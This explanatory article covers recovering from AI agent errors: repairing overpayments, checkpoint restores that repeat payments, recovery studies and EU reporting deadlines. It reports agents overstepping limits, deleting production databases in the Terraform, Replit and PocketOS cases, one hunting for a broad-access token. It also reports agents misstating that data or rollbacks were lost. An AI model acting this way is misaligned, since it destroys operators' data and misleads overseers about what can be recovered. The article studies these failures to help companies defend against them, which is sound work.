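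| 3. Preserve the records | Copies the trace, the agent's saved notes and the price list as they stand | The correction erases the prices that the agent read |
| 4. Correct the source | Enters the prices per item | Repaired records go wrong again when software copies from the list |
| 5. Find what depended on the wrong value | Lists the affected payments, notes, reports and stock orders | The company repairs only the errors that someone complains about |
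| 6. Repair | Cancels, reclaims or replaces each action, and deletes wrong notes | The restarted agent treats old errors as facts |
| 7. Restart under tighter limits | Lets the agent pay a few suppliers, with a person approving each payment | Any error the repair missed affects every supplier again |

A block on an agent's payments has to be in the payment software, since the agent may ignore an instruction to stop. Revoking credentials can't replace the block, because the bank will still send payments already in its queue.

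Step 5 depends on the audit trail. If each entry records which version of the price list the agent used, a query can find the 612 wrong payments. Otherwise, the company has to recalculate all 20,400 payments from those 17 days. It should also look for copies of the wrong prices outside the payments, such as in a cost forecast or a note the agent saved.

Those copies are why the agent's memory needs to be cleaned before a restart. In the Brandt example, an employee corrected the supplier's row but left the agent's note in place, so the agent restored the wrong account on its next run.

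Returning an agent to an earlier saved state often doesn't fix a failed run. It would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In 56 of the other 60, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

The agent that made the mistake shouldn't carry out the repair. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes a cleanup that went wrong in February 2026. He was using the programming agent Claude Code with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file that lists what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything a second time. He noticed, cancelled the command and told the agent to delete the duplicates.

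The original mistake had only created some unneeded systems. During the cleanup, the agent loaded an older copy of the file, which listed the live systems of an online course platform. It then had Terraform delete everything on the list, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The backups disappeared from his account too. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a backup he couldn't see and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion.

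### What the company can undo

An action is reversible if the company can restore the previous state exactly, for example by cancelling a payment the bank hasn't sent. It is compensable if the company can't erase it but can offset it with another action, such as a refund. It is irreversible if the company can neither undo nor offset it, for example when an agent emails one supplier's negotiated prices to a competitor.

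An action's category can change with time. A company may be able to cancel a payment on Monday but have to reclaim it on Tuesday. This is another reason to block first and to build in a delay between the agent's decision and its effect.

Suppose the manufacturer's bank sends each payment two days after the agent orders it. When the company halts the agent, 72 of the 612 overpayments are still pending and 540 have settled. Suppose also that a purchasing agent read the same price list. The list made the usual supplier's parts look expensive, so the purchasing agent placed 20 orders with a second supplier that actually charges more.

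| Action | Number | Repair | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending overpayments | 72 | Cancel them and pay the correct amounts | $28,800, which never leaves the company |
| Settled overpayments to regular suppliers | 500 | Deduct the excess from the next invoice | $200,000, probably recoverable |
| Settled overpayments to firms the company no longer uses | 40 | Ask for a refund | $16,000, some of which may never come back |
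| Stock orders not yet shipped | 8 | Cancel them and order from the usual supplier | Any cancellation fee |
| Stock orders already delivered | 12 | Return the parts, or keep and use them | The price difference or the cost of return |

The stock orders need separate treatment because the second supplier charged its normal price and owes no refund. For each order, someone has to work out whether the company would have placed it at the true prices, and whether cancelling it now would leave the factory short of parts. If a shortage has already stopped production, the company can't recover the lost time.

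Compensating actions can cause new errors. If a supplier has already returned the extra $400 and an employee also deducts it from the next invoice, the supplier ends up underpaid. The company should check each supplier's balance before making a correction, and label every correction with the number of the original payment so that software can block duplicates.

### Why restoring a saved state can pay an invoice twice

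Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and progress. If a run crashes, the software can restore the last checkpoint and continue from there. However, restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo the agent's actions in other systems. If the agent paid an invoice after the checkpoint, restoring it removes the agent's record of the payment but doesn't bring the money back. The agent then finds an approved invoice that appears unpaid and pays it again.

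Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique identifier attached to each request. If the bank receives the same key twice, it makes only one payment and returns the first result. This works when a program resends exactly the same request. But after an agent is restored to an earlier state, its language model writes the request again and may generate a new key, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment.

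Wang and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised duplicate transfers by their key. When a crash after the transfer caused the software to restore a checkpoint, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials. It never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore. They tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, but found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

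Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also bring back an approval it has already used. In the same study, the restored agent held a single-use approval code and had no record of using it. A server that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used codes rejected it. A dishonest employee could exploit this to reuse a manager's approval of one deletion for another.

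Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested whether the order in which an agent acts and records the action could prevent errors in recovery. They built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and its record. When the action came first, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, usually because the agent repeated an action it had already taken. When the record came first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened. Of the 30 payment workflows, recovery went wrong in 28 when the action came first and 29 when the record did.

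These rates come from failures that the researchers triggered at the worst possible moment, so they don't show how often a company would pay twice. In the broader part of the same study, recovery lost track of an outside effect in only 40 of 1,735 runs, mainly because few tasks affected anything outside the test environment.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures that arose naturally. Their agents wrote short programs that made several changes in a row, such as adding a product to a cart and then placing an order. Sometimes a program failed after making only some of its changes, and the agent rewrote it and tried again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent then did something harmful that was still uncorrected when the run ended. After adjusting for how they chose the cases, they estimated the rate at about 25%, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%.

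Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an earlier action. In the other ten, the agent deleted something or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Duplicate protection would miss those ten unless the harmful action matched an earlier one. Nearly all the cases came from one simulated shopping application, and only 9 of the 200 sampled runs used models from 2026, so current agents may behave differently.

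In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov also asked a model to label each operation with its own identifier. This did not detectably reduce harm. When the software reported that an identifier was already in use, the model chose another.

Software can instead recognise a repeated request by its content. On the recorded runs, this would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but it would also have matched changes the task required in 30 cases. An invoice agent would have the same problem if it made two genuine payments of $900 to one supplier in a week.

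For invoices, the payment software can build the key itself from the supplier number and the invoice number, which stay the same however the agent words its request. This still depends on the agent passing on the right invoice number, so the software should also check the bank's records before any retry. Companies can't assume that a payment service will require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout standard makes the key mandatory in its ordinary web interface but optional in the version for agent tools.

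Zheng and colleagues propose a separate program that logs every irreversible action and compares it with what a restored agent tries to do. If the agent's new request means the same thing as the logged one, the program returns the earlier result without acting again. If the requests differ, it blocks the new one until someone explicitly allows it. They haven't built the program, and the language model it would use to compare requests could make mistakes. There is little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back.

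### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform where people build software with an AI agent. The agent deleted his production database, which held his live data, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. It was working in development, where programmers try things out, but it also had access to production.

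Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then tried the rollback and it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. He posted about both the deletion and the successful rollback on 18 July, so he probably had the data back within about a day.

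Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had backups and could restore a project's entire state with one click, as The Stack reports. Replit began separating development databases from production ones and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

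### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume and searched for a token that would let it do so.

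The agent found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway did offer them, but admits the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the deletion ran immediately and without a request for confirmation.

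When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that deleting a volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Crane believed the recent backups were gone, because Railway's documentation said that deleting a volume deleted its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

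Railway restored the database on Sunday from separate disaster backups it keeps at another site. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took 30 minutes once the two were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, most of which passed before anyone at Railway confirmed that recovery was possible. A company can shorten that wait by finding out in advance which backups its provider holds and whom to call.

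Because the backup was old, the restored database was also missing some newer customers, whom the payment company Stripe was still charging. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks, though he wrote this before the full recovery.

Railway has since changed the interface that the agent used. Deletions through it used to be immediate, but they now take effect after 48 hours, and the customer can cancel them until then. The delay applies whether a person or an agent requests the deletion.

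The agents in both cases misstated or exaggerated what was lost. An employee should test the backups and ask the provider before accepting an agent's claim that data is gone. These cases may make recovery look easier than it is, since Lemkin and Crane both dealt directly with a chief executive after their posts spread widely.

### Whom the company has to notify

Some failures trigger a legal reporting deadline, which may fall before the company has finished the repair. The deadlines below are from EU law.

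| Kind of failure | Who must report | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data lost, altered or exposed (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | When it becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Major technology incident in finance (Digital Operational Resilience Act) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | When the firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
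| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system (AI Act) | The system's provider | When the provider becomes aware of it | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Under the GDPR, accidental deletion can count as a breach even if nobody stole anything, so a case like PocketOS's could require a report. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell those affected directly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so the rule may have changed.

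The AI Act's reporting duty and logging rules will have little effect before December 2027. Contracts with customers, banks and insurers can set shorter deadlines than the law does.

The GDPR's 72-hour notification period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, so the manufacturer's 14-day detection delay wouldn't count towards it. But if the fault had corrupted customers' personal records, a three-day search for the cause could have used up the whole period. The GDPR lets an organisation report what it knows and send the rest later, so someone should decide whether to notify while others are still preserving the records.
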